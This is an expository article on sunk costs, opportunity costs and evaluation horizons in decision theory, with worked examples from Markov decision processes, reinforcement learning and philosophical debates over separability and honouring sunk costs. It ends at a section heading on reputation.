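# Sunk costs and evaluation horizons in decision theory for artificial agents

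## The choice to continue or abandon, and the period that counts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Computer scientists also apply the word to companies and machines. Many actions take time, so an agent often has to decide partway through whether to continue or stop. For example, a firm may have built half an office block when the property market falls, or a program may have searched for hours and found nothing. To compare continuing with stopping, the agent adds up the gains and losses of each, and it first needs to know which ones to count.

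Economics textbooks give a short rule for past spending, which is to ignore whatever you cannot get back. There is no equally short rule for future consequences. They can arrive tomorrow or in thirty years, and someone has to decide how far ahead to count them. For an artificial agent, that is often the designer.

### Sunk, avoidable and opportunity costs

A sunk cost is one that the agent has already incurred and that no available option can recover. If a builder can resell unused bricks at half price, only the other half of their cost is sunk. A cost can also be sunk before any money is paid. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016), official guidance on business cases, treats a cost as sunk once an organisation has irrevocably committed to it. The guidance tells appraisers to leave out sunk costs, on the grounds that evidence should bear on spending over which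 the organisation still has discretion.

An avoidable cost is one that the agent bears under some available options but not others. The price of a cinema ticket is avoidable until the customer pays it, and sunk afterwards if the cinema gives no refunds. Some future costs are also unavoidable. A company with five years left on an unbreakable lease owes the rent whether or not it keeps the factory running, so the rent is irrelevant to that decision.

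The third kind of cost is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that the agent gives up by choosing an option. Suppose a utility has spent $20 million on a power plant that has no resale value and needs another $10 million to finish it, while $5 million would build an equally useful plant of another design. The $20 million is sunk and the $10 million is avoidable. Finishing the first plant also has an opportunity cost, because it means passing up the same benefit for $5 million less. A manager who looks only at the unfinished plant and its budget will miss the opportunity cost.

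### Expected utility and decision trees

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. When an option could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where such numbers could come from. In its example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and the traveller chooses between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities. If the traveller is indifferent when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would describe the same traveller equally well.

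John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition, Independence, requires that a comparison of two lotteries ignore whatever they have in common. The argument for ignoring sunk costs is similar, since a past cost is common to every option still open. Independence has had critics since the early 1950s, when Maurice Allais produced examples in which many people violate it without seeming foolish.

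When one choice leads to another, a table of options and outcomes becomes awkward, so decision theorists draw a tree instead. Choice nodes mark the points where the agent chooses, chance nodes mark events the agent doesn't control, and terminal nodes mark the final outcomes. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. At the first choice node, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail free. If he sails free, he reaches a second choice node, where he can stay on the island forever or continue home. He would most like to sail free and then continue home, but he knows that once he hears the sirens' song he will want to stay.

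A naïve Ulysses picks the path he likes best and sets off unbound, but he will not keep to his plan at the second node. A sophisticated Ulysses works backwards. He first asks what he will do at the second node and finds that he will stay, so he compares life on the island with being tied to the mast and chooses the mast. Most decision theorists think working backwards is the right way to analyse a decision tree, though some defend a third policy, resolute choice, in which an agent in suitable cases keeps to the plan that looked best at the outset.

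### A test for honouring sunk costs

People do continue with things because of what they have already put into them. Calling this a "fallacy" assumes that it is a mistake, so philosophers often use Robert Nozick's more neutral phrase, "honouring sunk costs". Ryan Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), gives a test for it. Suppose someone paid $100 for an opera ticket two weeks ago. Tonight they would enjoy the opera, but they would enjoy staying in more, and if they had found the ticket on the pavement, they would stay in. If they go anyway, they are honouring a sunk cost. In general, an agent honours sunk costs when it continues but would have stopped if the cost had not been sunk and all else had been equal.

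Suppose someone who bought a $100 ticket still wants to go to the event, and anyone without a ticket must pay $1,000 at the door. Had this person never bought the ticket, they would have stayed at home, because $1,000 is too much. Yet nobody would say that they are going because of the $100. Doody answers that when we ask what the person would have done had they not spent the $100, we must hold fixed what they face tonight, including free entry. In a decision tree, this means removing everything before the present choice node and asking what the agent would choose if the tree began there. Separability requires this choice to match the actual one, and an agent that honours sunk costs appears to violate it.

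Doody acknowledges that the test detects only cases where past spending changes the decision. An opera-goer who feels some pressure to go because of the $100 already spent, but stays home with a fever, still passes.

It is also hard to say exactly what "all else" includes. If unused opera tickets exploded, a ticket holder would have an excellent reason to attend, and the reason would not be the price. If the holder would stay at home once the explosive was removed, despite having bought the ticket, the sunk cost was never the motive. Guilt is harder to classify. Suppose that wasting a ticket reliably makes its owner miserable for a week. If the comparison removes the purchase but keeps the misery, the owner would go either way and is not honouring a sunk cost. If removing the purchase also removes the misery, the same behaviour counts as honouring one. Doody does not think it is always obvious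 what to hold fixed, and much of the dispute over whether honouring sunk costs is irrational depends on this.

An experimenter can often give two copies of a program the same present situation but different records of past spending, and compare what they do. With people, this comparison usually has to stay hypothetical.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the mathematics for artificial agents that act step by step uses the Markov decision process. In "Planning with Uncertainty", a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth give it four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The rewards include the costs of acting, so a payment counts as a negative reward in the step where it falls. When a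 project succeeds or is abandoned, it can lead to a stopping state, where nothing further happens and every later reward is zero.

Their small example concerns Sam, who decides each weekend whether to party or relax.

| Sam's state | Action | Reward this weekend | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.70 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.50 |
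| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.10 |

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, such as "party when healthy, relax when sick". The value-to-go is the expected total of rewards and costs from now on under a given policy.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* explain that how you arrived at a state makes no difference, only what you do now. If the state doesn't record sunk costs, a policy that maps states to actions can't take them into account, because two histories that lead to the same state get the same action. If a designer adds past spending to the state, the policy can take it into account.

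### Where an evaluation starts and where it ends

Any such sum covers an evaluation period, which has a starting point and an end point. Sunk costs raise a question about the starting point, namely whether the sum may include anything from before the present choice. "Horizon" can mean either the end point or the time from now until then.

Public bodies write rules for when an evaluation period starts and how long it lasts. The Green Book, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, calls the first year of an appraisal year 0. According to the official notice *Forthcoming change*, this is generally the first year with any social costs or benefits. An earlier edition of the Green Book tied the length of the period to the useful life of the assets under consideration, so a bridge would be evaluated over a longer period than a fleet of buses.

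For artificial agents, Poole and Mackworth define the planning horizon in *Agent Design Space*, another part of Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, as how far ahead the agent looks when it decides what to do. A dog that comes when its owner calls is acting for a reward a few seconds off, and plausibly never acts for one that is months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. The horizon may be a fixed number of steps, an unknown number or infinite, and a discount factor can make distant rewards fade gradually. (In reports of AI progress such as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, "time horizon" means something else, the length of the tasks that a model can finish, measured by how long they take a human expert.)

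Sam's best choice can change with the number of weekends counted, even when Sam's tastes and the odds of illness stay the same. Suppose Sam is sick and only this weekend counts. Partying brings 2 and relaxing brings 0, so Sam parties. If next weekend also counts, Sam will party then in either state, because it is the last weekend counted, for 10 if healthy and 2 if sick. Relaxing now is therefore worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while partying now is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, so Sam should relax. If Sam is healthy, partying first is better over one, two or three weekends, but relaxing first is better over four, by 30.50 to 30.42.

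A decision tree has to end somewhere, and most terminal nodes have consequences beyond them. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) studies trees that a decision-maker has cut short for lack of time or computing power, and assigns each cut a number to represent the consequences beyond it. Chess programs do something similar when they score a position without playing the game out. Leaving the number out amounts to valuing everything past the cut at zero.

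### A project with three payments

For example, an agent might choose between a project that costs 10 in each of three periods and pays 50 in the third, and a side job that pays 4 a period. The agent cannot do both in the same period, but it can take the side job after finishing the project.

| Period | Work on the project | Take the side job throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay 10 | Receive 4 |
| 2 | Pay 10 | Receive 4 |
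| 3 | Pay 10, receive 50 | Receive 4 |
| 4 onwards | Receive 4 (side job) | Receive 4 |

All the amounts are certain, so the agent doesn't need probabilities, and one unit of money is worth one unit of utility. An unfinished project has no resale value, so each payment is avoidable until the agent makes it and sunk from then on. The opportunity cost of each period on the project is the 4 that the agent could earn from the side job.

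Modelling the project as a Markov decision process requires a state that records how many payments the agent has made, because that number determines how many remain. It also determines how much the agent has spent, so an observer who sees the agent make the third payment cannot tell from that payment alone whether it continued because only one payment was left or because it had already spent 20. Doody's test can separate these explanations by giving the agent a project that somebody else has paid for up to the same stage and checking whether it still makes the last payment.

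## Why costs already paid cancel out

An agent that has made one of the project's three payments is 10 poorer whether it finishes the project or takes the side job. By definition, a sunk cost is the same under every available option, though people can misjudge whether a cost is sunk. For example, a deposit is not sunk if the seller would return it on request.

The argument also assumes that total value is a sum. If F(a) stands for everything that option a will bring from now on, and c for the cost already paid, then the total value of the option is

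V(a) = F(a) − c

Because V(a) and V(b) both include the cost already paid, c, the difference V(a) − V(b) equals F(a) − F(b) for any options a and b. Subtracting the same number from every option therefore never changes which one is best. Uncertainty about the future doesn't change this, because the average of F(a) − c is the average of F(a) minus c. An agent that has forgotten how much it spent can subtract its best guess from every option and get the same ranking.

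So the agent may include a sunk cost as long as it counts it in every option, but leaving it out gives the same ranking with less arithmetic.

Suppose the agent learns after the first payment that the prize has fallen from 50 to 25. Two payments of 10 remain, so continuing yields 25 − 20 = 5. Two periods of the side job yield 8, so the agent should stop. If the prize has fallen only to 30, continuing yields 10, which is more than 8, so the agent should continue. The table also shows what happens when the agent counts the 10 it has already paid.

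| Treatment of the 10 already paid | Prize 25: continue | Prize 25: stop | Prize 30: continue | Prize 30: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Charged to both options | −5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Charged only to stopping | 5 | −2 | 10 | −2 |
| Charged only to continuing | −5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An agent commits the sunk cost fallacy when it counts the 10 as a loss only if it stops, even though the 10 is gone either way. With a prize of 25, this mistake keeps the agent in a project it should leave.

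An agent that subtracts the 10 already spent from the value of continuing, but not from the value of stopping, quits too early. With a prize of 30, the whole project earns 0, while taking the side job from the start would have earned 12. Starting the project was a mistake, but the agent should still finish it because it can no longer earn the 12. If it stops now, it ends up with −2 overall, compared with 0 if it finishes.

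Before the first payment, the project is worth starting only if the prize exceeds 42. The prize needs to exceed only 28 to justify continuing after one payment, and 14 after two. An agent that ignores the past will therefore tolerate increasingly bad news about the prize as it proceeds, which an observer could easily mistake for attachment to the money it has spent.

### Cost as the alternatives still open

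The British economist Philip Wicksteed, in *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910), reached the same conclusion by distinguishing two senses of "cost of production". The first is the resources already used up on a thing, and cost in this sense "has no influence on the value of the thing produced". The second is the value of the open alternatives that the maker would have to give up. This opportunity cost determines whether the thing is worth making.

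In Wicksteed's example, a manufacturer buys machinery that can only make chairs, then discovers that tables would have paid better. The manufacturer can either keep making chairs or scrap the machinery and use the wood, money and their own effort elsewhere. If those resources would earn more elsewhere, the manufacturer should scrap the machinery. Otherwise the manufacturer should keep making chairs, regardless of any regret about buying the machinery.

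The manufacturer faces a new decision when the machine wears out. Suppose a chair sells for 8, needs 6 in materials and labour, and accounts for 5 of the machine's price. While the machine lasts, each chair brings in 2 more than its materials and labour cost. If the manufacturer has to buy another machine, each chair made on it loses 3. The price of the old machine is sunk, but the manufacturer can still avoid paying for a new one, so it is consistent to keep making chairs until the machine wears out and then not replace it.

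Wicksteed used the two meanings of cost to explain why two members of the same trade, in exactly the same position, may disagree about whether they are selling below cost. One includes what the capital and talent could have earned in another business when every option was still open. The other compares the price only with what the firm could do now, and finds that closing would be worse. Thirlby, in *Subjective theory of value and accounting cost*, similarly calls the difference between the economist's and the accountant's meaning of cost fundamental.

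Wicksteed knew that people don't always follow the principle. Share dealers sometimes hold on to stock they would never buy now, because selling would mean admitting a mistake. A seller can also accept too little by settling for an offer that covers the purchase price instead of looking for a better one. He thought such feelings mattered least in trades where misjudgements are routine. A publisher with a failed book, for example, sells the stock for whatever it will fetch, or destroys it if that is better for the rest of the business.

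In *Sunk Costs*, Bass sets out the standard argument by comparing two couples. Both are halfway to a resort, feel unwell and would have a better weekend at home. One couple has paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit, while the other has paid nothing but started with $100 less. The couples now have the same assets, options and prospects, so if the second should turn back, the first should too. For any agent with a sunk cost, we can imagine another with the same assets, options and prospects but no sunk cost. Bass doubts that only these three things can matter, because a past promise also seems to be a reason for acting.

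### Separability and Hammond's argument

The comparison with a twin applies separability, a condition Doody takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen. The cancellation proof covers only payments, but separability also excludes everything else that comes before the present choice node, including risks the agent has run and outcomes chance has ruled out. Subtracting a constant from every option does not show that these are irrelevant, so separability needs its own argument.

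The economist Peter Hammond offered one in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He considered rules that specify which choices are acceptable at every choice node of every finite decision tree, and imposed these conditions:

- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.
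- The rule treats the part of a tree that still lies ahead as a decision problem in its own right, and recommends the same choices there as in the original tree.
- The rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the consequences in question.

Hammond proved that behaviour meeting these conditions must follow a preference ranking that satisfies Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. If a small change in the odds also never makes an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

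Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short version of the step from trees to Independence. Suppose an agent chooses lottery p over lottery q. Now put a chance node in front of that choice, so that the agent reaches it with probability α and otherwise gets a third lottery, r. By separability, an agent that reaches the choice will again take p. Seen from the start of the larger tree, it has chosen

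αp + (1 − α)r over αq + (1 − α)r

If the agent's behaviour also follows a single preference ranking over whole lotteries, it must prefer the first mixture to the second, whatever r is, which is what the Independence axiom requires.

The condition about the part of the tree still ahead is separability, so Hammond's case for it rests on the idea that only consequences matter. What happened before a node cannot change the consequences the agent can still reach from it. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, Hammond adds that what an agent will do at a node isn't settled until it gets there and chooses. He therefore defines its behaviour at the node as its choice in a tree that starts there, which rules out any mismatch with earlier plans by definition. A critic who thinks earlier plans should carry weight will not accept this definition.

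What Hammond's theorem rules out also depends on what counts as part of a consequence. The AI model Claude's summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which Hammond reportedly called very good, lists sunk costs among the things that must be included in the consequences if they ought to affect the decision. A designer could treat "finished, after spending 20" and "finished, after spending 10" as different consequences and assign them different values. An agent with those values could honour sunk costs without breaking any of Hammond's conditions. The theorem therefore restricts an agent only once someone has decided which features of an outcome count, much as Doody's test depends on what one holds fixed.

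### Risks that the agent has already run

Mark Machina objected in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that Hammond's argument assumes what critics of Independence deny. He was defending agents whose preferences are not linear in probability. An expected utility maximiser values an extra percentage point of probability the same whether it raises a chance from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%. Many people value the move to certainty more. For them, the value of one possible outcome can depend on what else might have happened.

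Allais's lotteries show how this leads to trouble in a decision tree. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents a version, adapted from Machina, in which the agent chooses only after learning whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it is not, both problems offer the same choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. An agent that obeys separability must choose the same way both times, so it ends up with either B and D or A and C, even though it wanted B and C at the start.

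Machina answers that the agent should not treat the two situations alike. In one it has just escaped an 89% risk of getting nothing, and in the other it has just missed an 89% chance of a million. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he writes that a risk the agent bore but that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed". The agent can therefore take the sure million in one case and the gamble in the other.

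His best-known illustration is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the decision tree began here, the mother would toss again, and she would have the same reason to toss again after every result. She gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance.

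Machina's objection concerns things that might have happened, so it gives less support for counting sunk costs than it may seem to. If a Machina-style agent pays for a test well and finds no oil, it can take into account that it might have struck oil. But the objection gives it no new reason to take into account the drilling bill, which it would have paid either way.

One reply from defenders of separability concerns an agent who has Allais's preferences but chooses separably. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* calls her Frieda. Before the draw Frieda prefers C, but she foresees that she will take the sure million when the time comes and end up with D. She would therefore pay to bind herself to C, which leaves her worse off for certain than if she had followed the same course for free. Machina's agent avoids this loss by keeping to C without being bound, but its choice then depends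 on outcomes that can no longer occur.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, treats violations of Independence as mistakes the agent could have foreseen. He quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his own answers to Allais's questions violated Independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 considers adding a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. The price of the car is common to both options, so it should cancel, and the man's mistake was to let it make the radio look cheap. The analogy is persuasive for someone who, like Savage, comes to see the Allais choices as an error, but less so for someone who has thought about them and still prefers B and C.

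Gul and Lantto look for a middle position. They accept that disappointment or elation might change a choice, but only if the risk has changed what the agent can get. Suppose p was among the best lotteries available at the start, and the agent reaches a later node where p is still available and every other available lottery was also available at the start. The agent has lost nothing it wanted and gained nothing new, so p should still be among its best choices. Under mild conditions, they prove that this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which says that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than Independence and allows many of the choices that expected utility theory forbids.

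They also prove that betweenness is equivalent to a computational property. Suppose a commuter has two equally good plans: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving in the rain and walking in the sun should then be just as good. If it isn't, the commuter can't work out what to do in the rain without knowing the plan for sunshine. A large tree can be solved piece by piece only if the pieces don't depend on one another in this way, so a designer who gives up betweenness as well as Independence also gives up a convenient method of calculation.

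*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the dispute depends on what the agent ultimately cares about. If Frieda cares about risky prospects for their own sake, her changing choices may be a correct response to changing prospects, and nobody has shown that they are irrational. If she cares only about outcomes, paying to bind herself is a mistake, but she can avoid it by sticking to her plan. In either case, the argument from dynamic choice fails to show that a rational agent must satisfy Independence, though maximizing expected utility is still one good way to avoid Frieda's loss.

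### When utility is not a sum

An expected utility maximiser satisfies Independence, but its past losses can still change what it does. Take an agent with logarithmic utility, which values every doubling of its wealth equally. Someone offers it a bet that costs 30 and has an even chance of paying 80.

With wealth of 100, the agent will have 150 if it wins the bet and 70 if it loses. Its expected utility is ½ ln 150 + ½ ln 70, the same as the utility of a certain wealth of √(150 × 70), or about 102.5. That is more than 100, so it accepts. With wealth of 40, it will have 90 or 10. Taking the bet is then equivalent to having a certain wealth of √(90 × 10) = 30, which is less than 40, so it refuses. The agent is indifferent at a wealth of 75 and accepts the bet at any higher wealth.

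If the agent started with 100 and has lost 60, the loss makes it refuse what it would otherwise have accepted. The cancellation proof fails here because the lost 60 is inside the logarithm and cannot be separated into a term that is equal for all options.

Yet the agent is not honouring a sunk cost. Another agent that has always had 40 would refuse the same bet. The loss affects the choice only through the agent's present wealth, so knowing that it has 40 is enough to predict its choice. This is why Bass gives the second couple $100 less to begin with. The loss also makes the agent more cautious, whereas people chasing their losses take more risk.

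With exponential utility, even this effect disappears. Let the utility of wealth x be −e^(−ax), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. If present wealth is w and an option adds a random amount X to it, expected utility is

e^(−aw) × E[−e^(−aX)]

where E means the average over what may happen. Past losses affect only w, and w affects only the factor in front. That factor is positive and the same for every option, so the agent can divide it out, much as it could subtract the 10 in the project. In the bet, X is 50 or −30. An agent with a = 0.01 accepts it at any level of wealth, and an agent with a = 0.02 refuses it at any level. Utility that is linear in money has the same property. Among smooth utility functions that increase with wealth, only the linear and exponential kinds do.

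### Value-to-go and reward-to-go

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual objective is the expected sum of rewards, so past rewards cancel, and the standard methods make use of this. Many of them rely on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which defines the best achievable value-to-go from a state s:

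V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a now, and the sum weights the value-to-go of each possible next state s′ by its probability. The formula leaves out everything the agent received before reaching s. In the original project, with a prize of 50 and three periods counted, the value-to-go is 20 at the start, 30 after one payment and 40 after two. It rises by 10 after each payment because that payment is no longer counted.

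Policy gradient methods work differently. They adjust the numerical settings θ of a policy directly, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The policy gives each action a probability π(a | s). After a run of T steps, a basic version of the method changes the settings in the direction

Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The formula multiplies it by the total reward of the run, so it gives an action at step 50 credit or blame for rewards that arrived at step 3. The reward-to-go version counts only rewards from step t onwards:

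Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (rₜ + … + r_T)

Both versions give the same result on average. By the time the agent chooses at step t, its earlier rewards add up to some fixed number c, whichever action it takes. Their average contribution is c times the average of ∇log π(a | s) over the actions, and that average is zero:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. This is the cancellation argument in a form suited to learning from samples.

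The project after one payment, when the prize has fallen to 25, illustrates this. Suppose the policy continues half the time, and a single parameter θ controls the odds so that ∇log π is ½ for continuing and −½ for stopping. If the return counts only future amounts, a run that continues contributes ½ × 5 = 2.5 and a run that stops contributes −½ × 8 = −4, for an average of −0.75. Subtracting the 10 already paid from both returns changes the contributions to ½ × (−5) = −2.5 and −½ × (−2) = 1, but the average is still −0.75. Either way, training pushes the policy towards stopping. If the 10 were subtracted only from runs that stop, the average would be 1.75, and training would push the policy towards continuing because of the earlier payment, which is the sunk cost fallacy.

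Leaving out past rewards doesn't change the average estimate, but it usually makes the estimates less noisy, because past rewards tend to differ from run to run for reasons that have nothing to do with the present action. Subtracting a number that stays the same across runs, called a baseline, can also reduce noise, and programmers often do this.

### When the state must record past spending

All this assumes that the state contains everything that affects the future. Sometimes the state must therefore reflect past spending, most obviously when the agent has a fixed budget. Suppose the agent may spend at most 25 on the project. After one payment it has 15 left, which covers the second payment but not the third, so it should stop however large the prize is. If it had 20 left, it could finish. A policy based only on the number of payments made would choose the same action in both cases.

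To account for its budget, an agent needs to know only the amount left. Two agents at the same stage of a project, each with 15 left to spend, should make the same choice, even if far more has already been spent on one project than on the other. Past spending can still help predict future costs. A builder whose first two floors cost double the estimate should expect the third to run over as well, and an agent in that position needs the record of past costs for its forecast.

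Past costs may not cancel when the objective is not a sum. An agent that maximises the logarithm of its final wealth must have its current wealth in the state. Other objectives require a running total that serves only as a record. Suppose a designer rewards an agent only if its total earnings, counted from the start, end at zero or above. The agent then maximises its chance of breaking even. It can stop and earn a certain 8, or continue with an even chance of gaining 14 or losing 2. Continuing earns 6 on average, so an agent that maximised expected earnings would stop.

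If the break-even agent has spent nothing so far, it also stops, because stopping guarantees it 8, which meets the target. If it has spent 10, stopping leaves it at −2, which misses the target. Continuing gives it an even chance of ending at 4, which meets the target, or at −12, so it continues.

If the state includes the running total, the designer can give a single reward of 1 at the end of a run that breaks even. The objective is then a sum of rewards again, so the Bellman equation and reward-to-go both apply. Methods based on them will correctly find a policy that continues after spending 10 where it would otherwise have stopped. By Doody's test this agent honours sunk costs. It does so because the designer chose an objective that includes gains and losses from before the present choice.

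## Arguments that honouring sunk costs can be rational

Some philosophers and economists argue that agents with more ordinary aims than breaking even can also have good reasons to continue because of what they have spent. They treat the formula V(a) = F(a) − c differently, where F(a) is the value of what is still to come and c is the sunk cost.

Some of these arguments rely on past spending as evidence. The agent has to estimate F(a), and its spending record can improve the estimate. Other arguments concern the effects of stopping, such as a damaged reputation or weaker self-control. These are future costs, so they belong in F(a). In both cases the agent gets a better estimate of F(a), and the sunk cost c still cancels when the agent compares its options.

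A few arguments go further, to the claim that the past is a reason in itself. On this view, the agent's current choice can make a past cost matter more or less, so the past contributes different amounts to the value of different options, and c no longer cancels when they are compared.

### Past spending as evidence

Bass's example stipulates that the two couples have the same prospects, but a real agent has to estimate its prospects, and past spending may be some of its best evidence. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people can rationally respond to sunk costs in a broad range of situations, because of the information the costs carry, concerns about reputation, or limits on money and time. Their point about information contradicts the assumption that an agent loses nothing by ignoring past spending.

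Information from past failures can favour either continuing or stopping. Suppose a prize is certainly in one of ten boxes, and each box costs the same to open. The first box has a 1 in 10 chance of containing it. After eight empty boxes, the next has a 1 in 2 chance, so every failure makes continuing more attractive. Now suppose a mine is equally likely to be rich or barren, and each dig in a rich mine strikes ore half the time. The first dig has a 1 in 4 chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the mine is rich has dropped from 1 in 2 to 1 in 9, and the next dig has only a 1 in 18 chance of success. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* gives an everyday example of the second kind, in which someone whose diets have all failed should expect the next one to fail too, unless they do something quite different.

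Past spending can also be evidence of reasons that the agent has forgotten. On the discussion forum LessWrong, kpreid summarises a post arguing that previous costs are a proxy for previous estimates of value, which may contain information that present estimates lack. In the three-payment project, the first payment made sense only if the agent expected a prize of more than 42. Suppose the agent has lost its notes and now estimates the prize at 25. If it considers the two estimates independent and equally reliable, and has no other evidence, it should expect a prize of at least 33.5, halfway between them. It would then expect to have at least 13.5 left after the two remaining payments, compared with 8 from the side job, so it should continue. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics* (2011), base a theory of sunk-cost bias on this kind of limited memory.

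The inference fails if the agent remembers why its estimate fell. For example, if the customer has cut the prize to 25, the old figure is out of date. More generally, an agent midway through a project usually knows more about it than it did at the start, so its earlier judgement deserves extra weight only when the agent has since lost information.

All of this is consistent with the cancellation argument. The payment of 10 matters only because it shows what somebody once believed, so an agent that had spent nothing but found the earlier estimate in a file should also continue.

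Limits on money and time work differently, because past spending changes what the agent can still do. Suppose an agent started with 30, has made two payments of 10, and can finish its project for another 10 and receive 50. A rival project costs 15 and pays 60. The rival would net 45 and finishing would net 40, but the agent has only 10 left and can't afford the rival, so it should finish. Past spending matters here only because it determines how much the agent has left, and the same is true under logarithmic utility. Time can have the same effect: someone two years from retirement may stay with a project because a better one would take five years.

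### Self-control

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against the economists' rule for a reason unrelated to evidence, in his lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) and again in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He imagines someone who thinks it would be good to attend many concerts this year but knows they will often not feel like going out on the evening itself. They buy tickets in advance, even though the box office will still have some on the night, because they know they will not want to waste them. They still stay home on some evenings out of lethargy, but they go more often than they otherwise would.

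For example, the concertgoer might value the concert at 12 in advance and an evening at home at 8. On the night they are tired and the concert seems worth only 6, so without a ticket they would stay in. But if wasting a ticket feels like a loss of 3, staying in is worth only 5, and they go. Their tendency to honour sunk costs acts as a self-imposed penalty for staying in.

Nozick took the problem from the psychologist George Ainslie, who studied how a small reward that is close can look better than a larger, later one. Ainslie's remedies include making the small reward unavailable, betting with someone that you will resist, and not dwelling on its attractions. Buying the ticket early is another remedy. But the tired person at home really does prefer to stay there, so why should the earlier preference take priority? Nozick answers that the moment of temptation is unrepresentative, because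 the person prefers the larger reward for most of the time before it and is glad afterwards to have chosen that reward. He offers this as a guide that other considerations can override.

He concludes that ignoring sunk costs may be right for maximising monetary profits but is not a good general principle of decision. He rejects the premise that someone who makes the best choice at each moment, by their preferences at that moment, will also do best over the whole sequence.

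Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replies that the economists' doctrine survives intact. He points out that economists held it long before they used the phrase "sunk costs", as one conclusion of the theory of opportunity cost. According to Doody, much of Steele's criticism is that Nozick gives the wrong kind of reason. The usefulness of a disposition is a reason to want it, but not a reason for the act it produces. For example, someone terrified of spiders could keep one on the biscuit tin to stop themselves snacking, and the terror would be useful without being reasonable.

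The reply is that buying the ticket and deciding on the night whether to go are separate decisions. Buying early is a forward-looking choice, which the economists' rule permits, because the buyer pays now for a better chance of going later. The rule only rules out treating the money already spent as a reason to go on the night. It also permits people who know they will reason badly to plan around it. A strange consequence is that anyone who relies on this device should sometimes refuse a free ticket and pay for one, because a free ticket would not get them out of the house.

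Nozick has another argument that does apply on the night. Someone who has long kept a principle, such as never smoking another cigarette, has put a lot of effort into it. If they break it now, they have reason to doubt that they could keep any other principle, and their discouragement may make that doubt come true. The more effort they have made, the stronger the reason for doubt. Past effort matters here because it affects what a lapse would predict and cause. A person who weighs the pleasure of one cigarette against a likely return to smoking is counting future consequences, as the economists recommend.

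Honouring sunk costs is also an indiscriminate means of self-control. Reluctance to waste a ticket gets the concertgoer to go whether they feel lazy or have just heard that the soloist is ill.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on gwern.net, suggests that a bias towards continuing may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. A beginner on the violin, for example, gets little from the first months and may quit before the rewards arrive if they reconsider every week. But the benefits of practice are in the future, so a beginner who estimated them correctly would persist without the bias. The bias is useful only as a correction for underestimating those benefits.

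### Reputation and hiding a mistake

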